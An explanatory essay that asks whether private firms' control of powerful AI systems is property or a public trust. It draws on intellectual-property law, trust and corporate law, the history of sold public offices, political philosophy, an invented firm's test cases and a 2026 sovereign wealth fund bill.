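# Private control of powerful AI systems: property or public trust

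## What it means to control an AI system, and what a trust would change

Control of an AI system is the practical power to train, change, run, copy, withhold, direct or dispose of it. A few private firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have that power over the most capable systems. They decide who may use those systems, on what terms, and what the systems will do when a user asks. This power may be property, which a firm can use or sell much as it could a factory, or the firm may hold it in trust for the public, in which case only the public's purposes justify its use.

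A developer, meaning the firm that trains a powerful AI system and controls it afterwards, starts with a program that sets out a large network of calculations. The program processes enormous quantities of text, images or code and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, as it goes. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a finished model as two files, a simple one for the network's structure and a much larger one for the weights. Anyone with both files and enough computing power can run the system. Training takes months of work and a great deal of money, but copying is cheap. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on guarding weights in chip memory, a rival with a stolen copy could offer the same service at almost no extra cost.

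### Who holds what inside a firm

Talk of "the company's control" runs together at least five powers, which usually sit with different people.

The company legally holds the weights, but only staff with the right credentials can open or copy them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) estimates that commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. That value, together with governments' worries about national security, gives a company reason to keep the raw weights even from most of its own employees.

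Running the system takes computing power, which a developer may own or rent. *CloakLM* describes models that run on rented chips in data centres that several firms share. The owner of those machines does not control what the system answers, but it can switch the system off.

Researchers choose the data and methods used to train the system, and product staff write the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything. Both groups answer to the chief executive. From here on, "direction" means deciding what the system is trained or told to do, and for whom.

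Sales, policy and security teams grant and refuse access, write the terms of use, and close the accounts of people who break them.

The board of directors decides whether to sell the system. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, a merger or a sale of substantially all the assets ordinarily needs a shareholder vote as well. Publishing the weights for anyone to download usually needs no such vote, although it permanently gives up the exclusive control that a sale would pass to a new owner. Sale, merger, inheritance, seizure, licence and release are all forms of "transfer", the passing of control to others.

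Job titles vary between firms, and a founder with a majority of the votes may in effect hold all five powers.

### What the law protects

A developer that wants to keep others from using its weights has no clear property right to rely on. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that copyright protects weights, even though it covers software. American copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office asks whether a person exercised creative control over the work and actually formed it. Developers choose the data and the training method, but nobody picks the value of an individual weight. The Office compares a person who types a prompt to a client who briefs an artist, and Henderson and Lemley think a developer is at least as far removed from the final weights. The copyright statute also excludes procedures and methods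 of operation, and a set of weights is arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A reasonable counterargument is that courts treat verbatim copying of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, as infringement even though people cannot read it, and anyone who downloads weights also copies them verbatim. Henderson and Lemley consider this parallel but keep their view.

As of mid-2026, no American court had squarely held that copyright covers model weights, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a practitioners' guide whose American chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin. Other intellectual property rights offer no better protection, because bare numbers do not fit the categories of patentable invention and the United States, unlike the European Union, has no separate right in databases.

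The remaining forms of protection are secrecy and contract. The federal definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, requires that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the information has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. Weights behind a web service should meet both requirements. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, from WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, uses weights as its example of where such protection may work, since outsiders see only the output. A trade secret can count as property under the U.S. Constitution, but the owner's rights are narrow. The owner has a claim against theft, bribery and breach of confidence, but not against a rival who reverse-engineers the product or reaches the same result independently.

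It also does not keep engineers from taking their knowledge elsewhere. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that former employees had taken confidential material, including source code for its Grok chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin permanently dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to take secrets or that he had disclosed any. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Actual theft remains unlawful, but the ruling shows how much evidence a court wants before it will treat recruitment as misappropriation.

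Contracts give developers weaker control than their long terms of use suggest. The terms forbid customers to use a model's output to build competing models, and they impose various moral restrictions. But when Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under such terms; the firms had only suspended accounts. One likely reason is preemption, the doctrine by which federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that would recreate copyright where Congress withheld it.

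The difficulty grows once a developer publishes its weights. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) explains that some licences on published models bar using the model to improve a competing one. But *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the standard open-source licences are essentially copyright licences. If weights carry no copyright, there may be little to license. Somebody who gets the weights from a third party may also never have agreed to the licence terms.

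Other people may have copyright claims on a model's weights. Models memorise some of the works that developers train them on. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a court found that the weights contain a copy of a novel, making the model would itself infringe the novelist's copyright, and so would downloading it.

Company law defines control more clearly. The company, not its shareholders, owns the weights, so far as anyone does. But shares carry votes for the directors, so a buyer with enough shares gains control of the system without any transfer of files.

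Doubts about a developer's copyright in an AI system do not make the developer a trustee with a duty to hold the system for others. If the copyright claim fails, a rival with a lawful copy may run the system, but the public still has no say in how anyone runs it.

### Ownership in pieces

So far "ownership" has covered several different entitlements. The standard list comes from "Ownership" (1961), an essay by A. M. Honoré, an Oxford jurist who later held the university's Regius chair of civil law (Hodgson, 2012, *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)*). Honoré listed eleven incidents of ownership. An owner has the right to possess the thing, which includes keeping others out; to use it; to manage it, which means deciding how and by whom it is used; to take the income from it; and to dispose of the capital by selling it, giving it away or destroying it. The owner is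 protected against having it taken away, can pass it on at death, and holds it for no fixed term. The owner must not use it harmfully, and may lose it to creditors. When lesser rights such as a lease run out, they return to the owner.

Honoré did not think a person needs all eleven to count as an owner, and different people often hold different rights in the same property. A tenant has possession and use of a home, while the landlord receives the rent. Control of an AI system can be divided just as easily. A hospital that subscribes to the system has a limited right to use it. The firm's executives manage the system, and its board can sell it. Theincome goes to the company, and its shareholders hope to profit from it.

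The pieces of ownership also differ in kind. *'Standard Jural Relations of Ownership'* discusses Honoré alongside the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who separated rights from privileges, powers and immunities. A developer's freedom to run its own system is a privilege: others have no ground for complaint. Its ability to sell the system is a power, because a sale changes the buyer's legal position. A legislature or court could remove the power to sell the system without changing the privilege of running it.

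### Trusts, fiduciaries and public benefit corporations

A trust adds a duty to this kind of split. One party, the trustee, holds property or power for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries, or for a set purpose. Grey's *The Disintegration of Property* gives the example of a landowner who may leave his land idle, even though it would bring in a good income, until he conveys it to a trustee for someone else's benefit. Suppose the owner is a father who makes his sister the trustee and his small daughter the beneficiary. His sister now has the legal title. She can lease the field, collect the rent and sue trespassers, but she cannot spend the rent on herself or, unless the trust deed allows it, let the field go to waste. Grey observes that the freedom to waste the land has disappeared rather than passed to someone else. If a developer held its AI system on trust, its freedom to run the system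 for its own ends would disappear in the same way.

The aunt is a fiduciary, someone who has discretion over another's interests and must use it loyally and carefully for their benefit. Guardians, lawyers and company directors are fiduciaries too, so a fiduciary duty need not be a duty to the public. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider the interests of employees, customers or neighbours only to the extent that doing so benefits the stockholders financially.

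A public benefit corporation, or PBC, loosens that rule. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries on account of the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

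The first written ruling on how the balance works when control changes hands came in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash and accepted a rescue that gave two lenders the option to raise their combined stake from about 25% to about 85%, at a small fraction of the last share price. Other stockholders sued. In an ordinary company, the court would have asked whether the directors' process was a reasonable way to get the best price available, a test called *Revlon*. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this test does not fit a board with three interests to balance. He dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs challenged only the search for a better price and did not allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other two interests. A PBC board may therefore accept less than the top price to serve its purpose, but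 nothing in Cooley's account of the ruling suggests that it must. The students whom MPower exists to serve could not have brought the case.

### Two views and four questions

On the proprietary view, control of an AI system is the developer's property, and only general law and contract limit it. On the trust view, the developer holds control for the public and may use it only for the public's purposes. The two views give different answers to four questions.

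| Question | Proprietary view | Trust view |
|---|---|---|
| For whose benefit does the developer hold control? | Its own and its shareholders' | The public's |
| May the developer sell it? | Yes, to any lawful buyer at any price | Only if the sale serves the public purpose and the buyer takes on the same duties |
| Who may direct the system? | Whomever the owner appoints, for any lawful end | Whoever holds the post, for public ends only |
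| Who can demand an account? | Shareholders, and customers under their contracts | The public, or someone with authority to act for it |

The incidents of ownership can be separated, so a person need not accept every entry in one column. They could hold that shareholders may keep the income while the power to direct the system is held in trust, or that a developer may run its system as it likes but may not sell it freely.

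The proprietary view also allows a good deal of regulation. Honoré counted the duty not to use a thing harmfully as part of ownership, and an owner who obeys a safety rule is still an owner. Henderson and Lemley cite California's AI Transparency Act, which requires certain responsible-use terms to accompany models. A developer that complies still sets its own prices, keeps the profit and chooses its buyers for its own reasons.

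A regulated owner may make the choices that the rules leave open in its own interest, but a trustee may not, even when doing so would cause no harm. If the aunt takes a private commission from the farmer who rents the field, she must hand it over to the trust even if the child lost nothing. Regulation can copy particular duties of a trustee, such as keeping accounts or giving notice before a sale. Many such rules would narrow a developer's choices, but it would still be free to make the remaining ones for its own benefit.

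### An invented firm

Pellworth is an imaginary developer, an ordinary Delaware corporation that trained its own system and keeps the weights secret. Hospitals use the system to read scans and plan wards, banks use it to screen payments for fraud, and ministries use it to check tax returns and benefit claims. Rival products exist, but most of these customers would need a year or more to switch, and Pellworth can end their contracts with ninety days' notice. Four situations test the two views.

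1. Pellworth's board receives two offers for the company. The higher comes from a conglomerate that plans to close the hospital service and raise everyone else's prices. The other is a fifth lower, from a buyer that would bind itself to keep every current customer on present terms. The board wants to take the higher offer.

2. The chief executive has an engineer add a standing instruction. Whenever a question touches on him, his investments or the officials who are investigating him, the system is to lean his way and keep quiet about the instruction. Most of its answers stay accurate, and no customer can see the change.

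3. A candidate for national office campaigns on a promise to break Pellworth up. Her party pays for the system like any other customer and has kept to the terms of use. Six weeks before the vote Pellworth closes the party's account and gives no reason.

4. A government demands a copy of the system free of all restrictions, for uses that Pellworth's terms forbid to everybody, mass surveillance among them. Officials decline to explain what they want it for, and they warn that they will seize the weights if the firm refuses.

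## Public office: how a saleable possession became a trust

In eighteenth-century France a judge usually owned his post. He had bought or inherited it and could sell it when he retired, and his family counted it among their assets. Over the next century France, Britain and the United States came to treat posts like his as powers that the holder exercises for the public and may not sell. People who hold the trust view of AI control want a similar change.

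### Offices for sale

French kings sold posts because they needed money, mostly for wars. As Huang (2024) recounts in *The Sale of Offices, Corruption, and Formalization*, François I set up a bureau in 1523 to handle the proceeds. At first, an office went back to the Crown if the holder died within forty days of passing it on. In 1604 Henry IV made the posts truly heritable by letting holders escape that rule if they paid a yearly tax, the *paulette*, of one-sixtieth of the office's value. In the last decades before the Revolution there were about 70,000 of these posts, worth over 800 million livres, while the government's entire revenue in 1788 was no more than 500 million.

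The buyer of an office acquired both the title to it and a property right in it, called the *finance*. Only the king could grant the title, by formal letters, but the buyer could sell the *finance* or leave it to a child. A would-be judge needed legal training before he could buy an office, and some of the most powerful posts, such as intendant, were never for sale.

The sale of offices had serious defenders. Huang quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's judgment that it often helped the courts, because judges must be independent, and seriously harmed administration, where officials must answer to their superiors. A king could not easily remove a judge who owned his seat. A developer can defend ownership on similar grounds. If Pellworth owns its system, it has some basis for refusing a government that wants to use the system for mass surveillance, whereas an official whom that government can dismiss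 at will could lose the job for refusing. But modern judges are independent without owning their seats, because they have secure tenure and a fixed salary.

In August 1789 the National Assembly ended the sale of judicial and municipal offices and opened every office to all citizens, whatever their birth. Sitting magistrates kept their posts and their income until the Assembly could arrange to compensate them. But the sale of certain public functions returned early in the nineteenth century (Doyle 2009, *The Price of Offices in Pre-Revolutionary France*).

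England had banned some sales much earlier. The Sale of Offices Act 1551 applied to posts in the administration of justice, the royal revenue and the keeping of fortresses, and to clerkships in the main courts. Its stated aims were to prevent corruption and ensure that only fit people were appointed. A seller forfeited the office, the buyer could never hold it, and the bargain was void. Parliament also protected people who had dealt with a corrupt official by keeping his judgments and other acts before his removal valid.

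The ban had large gaps. It did not cover inheritable offices, and it let the chief justices go on disposing of the posts they had the right to fill. So when William Blackstone described English property law in the second volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1766), he listed offices among the "incorporeal hereditaments", inheritable rights with no physical substance, alongside tithes, annuities and rents. A man could hold an office for life, or for himself and his heirs. But Blackstone wrote that public offices, especially judicial ones, could not be granted for a fixed number of years, because if the holder died early, his executors might take over the post with the rest of his goods.

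Someone who bought an office might misuse it to recover the price, as a scandal in the Court of Chancery showed. In 1725 the House of Lords convicted the Earl of Macclesfield, who had just resigned as Lord Chancellor, of corruptly selling posts as masters of the court. The masters looked after money that litigants had paid into court. Some had used it to pay for their posts, and some had lost it in speculation.

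The Sale of Offices Act 1809 followed another scandal, in which the mistress of the army's commander-in-chief had traded in officers' commissions. It extended the ban to Scotland, Ireland and offices filled by the Crown, and made it a crime to buy, sell or broker offices covered by the ban. Anyone who advertised a broker's services owed £50 to whoever sued for it.

Even so, infantry and cavalry officers went on buying their commissions at prices fixed by royal warrant, and often paid an unofficial premium. Lord Cardigan reportedly gave £35,000 for command of the 11th Hussars in the 1830s, when the official price of a cavalry lieutenant-colonelcy was £6,175. The artillery and engineers never sold commissions. Their officers had to graduate from a military academy and then rose by seniority.

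The purchase of British army commissions ended on 1 November 1871. The *Regulation of the Forces Act 1871* shielded officers from punishment for past sales and compensated them for what their commissions would have fetched, including the customary premium. Britain and France both concluded that these powers should never have been private property, but promised to pay the people who had bought them in good faith. A legislature that turned control of AI systems into a public office would face the same claim for compensation from shareholders, who bought their voting shares under rules that allowed it.

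### Why an office came to be a trust

John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) argues that power over other people should not be inherited like land. Locke was answering Sir Robert Filmer, who had argued that kings inherit the authority God gave to Adam as a father. Locke replied that property exists for the benefit of its owner, but government exists for the benefit of the governed. Children may inherit their parents' goods because parents owe them support, but their need for support is no reason to give them power over strangers.

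In the *Second Treatise*, Locke described the power of a legislature as "fiduciary", meaning that the people grant it for certain ends and it returns to them if the legislators betray those ends. The people themselves, rather than a court, were to judge whether their rulers had broken the trust, and in the last resort they could resist.

Americans wrote the idea that office is a trust into their founding documents. Virginia's Declaration of Rights (1776) called magistrates the people's trustees and servants. It also rejected hereditary office, on the ground that privileges reward public service and nobody can inherit a record of service. A century later, a journalist drew the slogan "public office is a public trust" from Grover Cleveland's speeches for use in the 1884 presidential campaign.

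By then most American officials could not sell their posts, but many still made a profit from them. Nicholas Parrillo, a legal historian at Yale, traces the end of that practice in *Against the Profit Motive* (2013). Some officials collected fees from people who wanted something, such as the court clerks who charged immigrants for naturalisation. Others earned bounties for enforcing the law against unwilling people, such as the "tax ferrets" who kept a share of the taxes on hidden wealth they uncovered. Parrillo argues that legislators moved to fixed salaries because fees made clerks too eager to please applicants, and because bounties made citizens see the law as a racket, so fewer of them obeyed it willingly.

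Pellworth could have either problem. Its hospital customers pay for a service they want, so its system might favor the hospital over the patient. If a ministry paid Pellworth for every fraudulent benefit claim its system caught, the firm would have the same reason as a tax ferret to flag too many. Parrillo's history suggests that banning the sale of an office leaves a good deal of private interest in place. It does not show that profit always corrupts a public task, since fees and bounties paid for much of American government for a long time.

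### The marks of an office

A modern public office has five features, which did not all develop at the same time. A mandate sets its powers and purposes. The post is separate from the person who holds it, so a judge who retires gives up her powers. The holder cannot sell or bequeath the post. She may draw a salary but may not use her decisions to enrich herself. She must also account for how she uses her powers.

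The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti base their theory of corruption on this duty to give account. In *Political Corruption* (2021), they describe an institution as a set of connected roles, each with powers that come with a mandate. People in those roles owe one another an explanation of how their use of these powers fits the mandate, a duty Ceva and Ferretti call "office accountability". An official acts corruptly when she uses her powers for an agenda she could not justify in those terms, even if she gains nothing. A benefits clerk who moves a friend's claim to the top of the pile without taking money still acts corruptly, because he cannot justify the choice to his colleagues under the rules on who should come first.

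The chief executive of Pellworth who secretly tells the system to lean his way clearly fails this test. He could not defend the instruction as part of his job, which is presumably why he wants the system to keep quiet about it. But suppose he takes the plan to the board, and the directors approve it because they think a scandal would hurt the share price. He has then given an account to the people who appointed him, and they have accepted it, but the patients, taxpayers and voters who rely on the system's answers still know nothing. Office accountability can work as it should inside a company and still leave the public out, because the mandate comes from the company.

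Measured against the five marks, a chief executive looks more like a modern official than the French judge did.

| | French judge, about 1750 | Pellworth's chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Does a mandate set the powers? | Yes, the king's | Yes, the board's |
| Is the post separate from the person? | Partly: the king confers the title, but the holder owns the *finance* | Yes |
| Is sale or bequest of the post forbidden? | No | Yes, though a founder can sell or bequeath the shares that decide who fills it |
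| Is private gain from decisions forbidden? | No: litigants pay him fees | Only in part: he may not take bribes, but his bonus and shares grow with profits |
| Must the holder give an account? | Weakly: the king can seldom remove him | Yes, to the board |

So he does hold an office, and company law even stops directors from selling their seats on the board. But he has no public mandate, and therefore no duty to explain himself to the public. Blackstone recognised this distinction and included private offices in his list, such as that of a landowner's bailiff.

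### An office that nobody conferred

Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, doubts that a private actor can supply the missing mandate by behaving well. Her book *The Privatized State* (2020), about governments that hand their work to contractors and charities, starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that free and equal people may not have their rights and duties settled by another person's private will. General laws leave many of those rights unsettled, so somebody has to decide which applicant counts as disabled or how a prison rule applies to a particular prisoner. Cordelli argues that such decisions bind people rightfully only if whoever makes them has proper authority to act in everyone's name, and acts as part of a public administration with shared purposes and democratic control. A contract cannot specify every decision in advance, so a contractor has to make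 some of them by his own judgment. Even if he judges wisely and kindly, the claimant is still subject to a private will, which is the condition a state is supposed to end.

One may object that civil servants use their own judgment too, and that a well-supervised contractor could treat claimants better than a neglected public agency. Cordelli answers that a civil servant's discretion, unlike a contractor's, belongs to a system that citizens jointly authorise and can correct. This describes public administration at its best, so the argument is weaker where citizens have little real control over the agency.

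Cordelli's argument applies to some of what Pellworth does. Suppose the benefits ministry lets Pellworth's engineers choose how suspicious a claim must look before the system holds up payment. That choice determines which families wait for their money, and no public official has made it. The argument applies less to the hospital that uses the system to plan its wards or the bank that screens payments. Its conclusion also differs from that of the trust view. A trustee keeps the power and uses it for someone else, but Cordelli's reasoning implies that Pellworth should hand the choice back to the ministry.

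The most obvious objection to calling Pellworth's chief executive a public officer is that no government appointed him. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Hartwell* (1867), defined an office as a public station or employment that the government confers by appointment. The appointment fixes what the holder may do, identifies who can remove him, and gives his decisions authority. That authority is a problem for anyone who wants to restrain AI developers. If the chief executive holds a public office merely because so many people depend on his firm, then perhaps people ought to defer to his decisions, as they would to a judge's.

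Trust law has a partial answer in the *trustee de son tort*, or trustee "of his own wrong", a person whom nobody appointed but whom the law treats as a trustee because he has taken it upon himself to act as one. If the aunt who holds a field on trust for her small niece dies, and a neighbour starts to let the field and collect the rent as though he had taken her place, he must account to the child for every penny, even though nobody gave him the job. Lord Millett, in the House of Lords case *Dubai Aluminium v Salaam* (2002), preferred the name "de facto trustee" and stressed that such a person owes the full duties of a trustee, whether or not he was dishonest. The doctrine also avoids the problem of authority, because the neighbour acquires the duties of the role but no right to stay in it, and a court can replace him with a proper trustee.

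So a person can owe a trustee's duties without being appointed, but the neighbour owes them only because the field was already held on trust. If he had ploughed his own land, he would owe the child nothing, however much she relied on his grain. Public law has the same limit. Courts will often uphold the acts of a "de facto officer" whose appointment was defective, much as the 1551 Act upheld the judgments of a man who had bought his post. But in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the Supreme Court refused to extend this to a county board that a Tennessee statute had created unconstitutionally, holding that there can be no de facto officer without an office to fill.

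Pellworth built its own system, so in general it is using its own property. The benefits ministry is different because officials there already hold a power for the public. If Pellworth's engineers take over that power and decide which claims to delay, they have taken on an existing public role, and the comparison with the neighbour is fair. Even here the doctrine is narrow. In *Mara v Browne* (1896), an English case about trust money lost on bad mortgages, the Court of Appeal held that a solicitor who had helped to arrange the loans was not a trustee de son tort, since he had acted only as a solicitor. A developer that supplies a tool and leaves the decisions to officials is in much the same position.

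The argument therefore applies to particular public tasks that a developer has taken over. It cannot establish that control of the whole system is a trust, because it depends on the premise that the developer was handling something that already belonged to the public, which a defender of the trust view has to prove. The size of a developer's power might justify creating such a trust, but that would need a separate argument.

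### Leaving the system to a child

In May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a jury in Oakland about a negotiation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had wanted control of the organisation. According to Altman's testimony, when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said he had not thought about it much but that it might pass to his children (*Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies*, The Irish Times, 2026). Altman said he was uncomfortable with this. He explained that the founders had set up OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should be in charge of an AI that matched human abilities across every subject (Gold and Delouya, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026).

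Altman's account needs some caution because he was a defendant describing a rival. Musk was suing over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that Musk lost, but the verdict did not settle any question about inheritance.

Suppose Pellworth's founder owns shares with 60% of the votes and leaves them to his daughter, who is twenty-three and has never worked in the business. Nothing in ordinary company law would stop him, and she would control the system that hospitals, banks and ministries depend on. The arrangement resembles the French one, in which a family owned the *finance* and the king conferred the title. But the daughter would need only a valid will, without the legal training and king's letters that a French judge's son needed before he could sit.

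On the proprietary view, there is nothing wrong with a daughter inheriting control of an AI system from her father. Families pass on newspapers and arms manufacturers, and an heir who hires good managers may do better than a committee of strangers. But Locke objected to the reason for giving someone power, and his objection applies even when the heir is competent, as some hereditary judges were. The daughter gets her power because her father loved her, which is a good reason to leave her money but not to let her choose who runs a system that checks other people's benefit claims.

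Locke's distinction also suggests a remedy, which is to let the daughter inherit the dividends and give the votes to someone chosen for the task. Some companies' charters already do part of this by converting a founder's high-vote shares into ordinary ones when the founder dies. This stops control from passing to an heir, but leaves it with the other shareholders, who have no public mandate either.

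The doctrine of trustee de son tort does not help either, because the daughter has taken her father's shares, not somebody else's trust property. The ministries could add to their contracts a right to leave if control of Pellworth changes, but that would protect them only as customers. To stop the bequest itself, they would need a statute, a term in the company's charter or a trust that already bound the shares while the father was alive.

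## Arguments for and against a public claim on AI control

Nobody appointed Pellworth's chief executive to a public office, and Pellworth did not take over its system from a public owner, so any public claim to control the system needs other grounds. Three have some force: developers have great power over other people, build their systems out of other people's work, and expose other people to danger. A firm may also have promised to serve humanity, but that promise binds only that firm. Defenders of the proprietary view answer that whoever built and paid for a system should control it, and that ordinary regulation can deal with the rest.

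### Power over people who have no say

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with him. His standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him come and go as he likes. The master could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave has to keep him happy. Pettit calls this domination, which means that one person can interfere in another's choices and the other has no control over whether or how he does it. On this account, a legislature that taxes people does not dominate them if they control it, even if some of them hate paying.

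The argument against private control of AI applies this idea to developers:

1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's important choices and the other has no control over how it does so.
2. The developer of a powerful AI system can do this to people who depend on the system.
3. Domination is wrong even when the stronger party behaves well.
4. So the people who depend on the system are entitled to some control over how the developer uses its power.

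Refusing to serve someone may not count as interference. A baker who turns a customer away leaves her no worse off than if he had never opened his shop. But Pettit counts some refusals as interference, such as when a pharmacist refuses, for no good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine. Pellworth resembles the pharmacist when it closes the opposition party's account six weeks before an election, because the party has little time to find a replacement.

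Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, applies a similar idea to companies in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobedience, and that it is private when the people under it have no right to a say or an explanation. The comparison with government fits the workplace, her subject, better than it fits this case, because an employer directs a worker for most of the day, while Pellworth's terms govern what a hospital does with one product.

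The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Power and AI* (2022) that power is justified only if it serves good ends, is used through fair procedures, and is held by someone with the authority to use it. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its most capable model to about fifty vetted partners instead of releasing it publicly. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution*, Stanger (2026) accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that a single firm made the decision with no public deliberation. By Lazar's standard, Anthropic could have lacked the authority to decide for everyone even if it was right about the danger.

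Defenders of markets reply that customers can leave. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that people who share Pettit's ideal should welcome competition, because a seller whose customers can easily go elsewhere has no power to abuse. Anderson rejects this reply in the case of workers, comparing it to saying that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. Taylor would make leaving easier, which is possible for many of Pellworth's customers. The hospital needs a year to switch systems, but Pellworth can end its contract with ninety days' notice, so the hospital could spend nine months without a service. A law requiring eighteen months' notice would prevent that. Stanger also proposes letting users take their accumulated history to another provider, as they can with a phone number.

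Competition works less well if every developer has the same reason to refuse. If the candidate had promised to break up all the large developers, Pellworth's rivals might have turned her party away too. Competition also does little for people who are not customers. A woman whose benefit claim the system has flagged cannot switch to another provider, because the ministry chose Pellworth. But the ministry answers to her as a citizen, at least in principle, and could insist on making the final decision itself.

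The argument from power therefore supports giving people some protection against developers, but that protection need not be a trust. A trustee who answers to nobody has the same kind of power as Pettit's kind master. If the aunt who manages a field for her small niece is honest but answers to no court, the child depends entirely on the aunt's good character. Handing control to the government may not help either. Stanger describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to thirty days of early access to certain models. The government keeps its tests for choosing those models secret and does not plan to publish the detailed rules. Because the process is secret, citizens have no more control over it than over a private one.

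### Systems built from other people's work

Developers train their systems on books, pictures, code and conversations that other people made, and they draw on research that taxpayers funded. The argument from contribution goes from there to a public claim in two further steps:

1. The value of AI systems comes largely from what the public contributed.
2. Whoever contributes to the value of a thing has a claim on it.
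3. So the public has a claim on AI systems.

If relying on public knowledge gave the public a claim on AI, it would also give the public a claim on most inventions. The engineers who built the first jet engines relied on centuries of published physics, and nobody thinks this gave the public a right to run their factories. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known modern defence of strong property rights, the American philosopher Robert Nozick asks whether someone who pours a can of his own tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or merely wastes his juice. Nozick was questioning Locke's idea that people acquire things by mixing their labour with them, but his example also weakens a blogger's claim to part of a model trained on her posts along with trillions of other words.

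A better case for the contributors is that training differs from ordinary learning. An engineer who reads a physics textbook does not put its author out of work. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, point out that people who might once have hired an artist can use an image generator trained on artists' pictures, and the fee goes to the developer. People who get answers from a chatbot may also stop visiting the websites the answers came from, which then lose advertising income. Stanger reports that human visits to Wikipedia have fallen while bandwidth use by AI firms' data-collecting programs has risen by half. If developers are depleting a resource they did not make and still rely on, they have a reason to pay for its upkeep.

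The public's contribution to AI development supports a claim to money better than a claim to control. A company that supplies steel for a bridge can expect payment, but it cannot decide who crosses. Public research funding also usually gives the government only limited rights. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities and firms may own the inventions they make with federal research money. The government keeps a free licence to use them and can make the owner license them to others in limited circumstances.

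Contributors can still acquire some control if they set conditions before they hand over their work. Chan and colleagues proposed a public data trust in 2023 that would do this. They noted that one writer has no bargaining power, because a model trained without her work would be about as good, so a national board of trustees would bargain for everyone. The trustees would collect text and images from the internet, along with paid workers' ratings of models' answers, and license the collection to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money would go to funds for people whose work the developers use, much as Canada distributes a levy on blank CDs to its musicians. As a condition of the licence, the trustees could require outside audits or limits on how fast users may generate content.

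The plan depends on developers needing the trust's data. Chan and colleagues recognised that models might increasingly be trained on text generated by other models, and a developer that already had a copy of the internet would have little reason to sign. By 2026 the leading proposals focused on the companies' shares instead.

### Sharing the profits and sharing the votes

The most ambitious of these proposals is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. It opens with the argument from contribution, calling AI "a public resource" that draws its value from humanity's collective intelligence. Any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of every class of its stock. If the company later issued more shares,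 the government would receive enough of them to keep its half. The bill defines AI to include data centres, chips and advanced robots as well as large models. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business within ninety days.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares and cast the votes. The President would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The commission would elect as many company directors as its votes allowed. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this hurt other shareholders. The bill would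 protect them from lawsuits for doing so and override the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use them to coordinate competing companies.

The fund would also pay for benefits. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a yearly payout of 5% could give every American more than $1,000. That would take $350 billion a year, and it is not clear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payout may require the sale of shares. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so to send $350 billion to a fund that owned half of each company, they would have to pay out about $700 billion in total. Otherwise, the money would have to come from shares the commission chose to sell.

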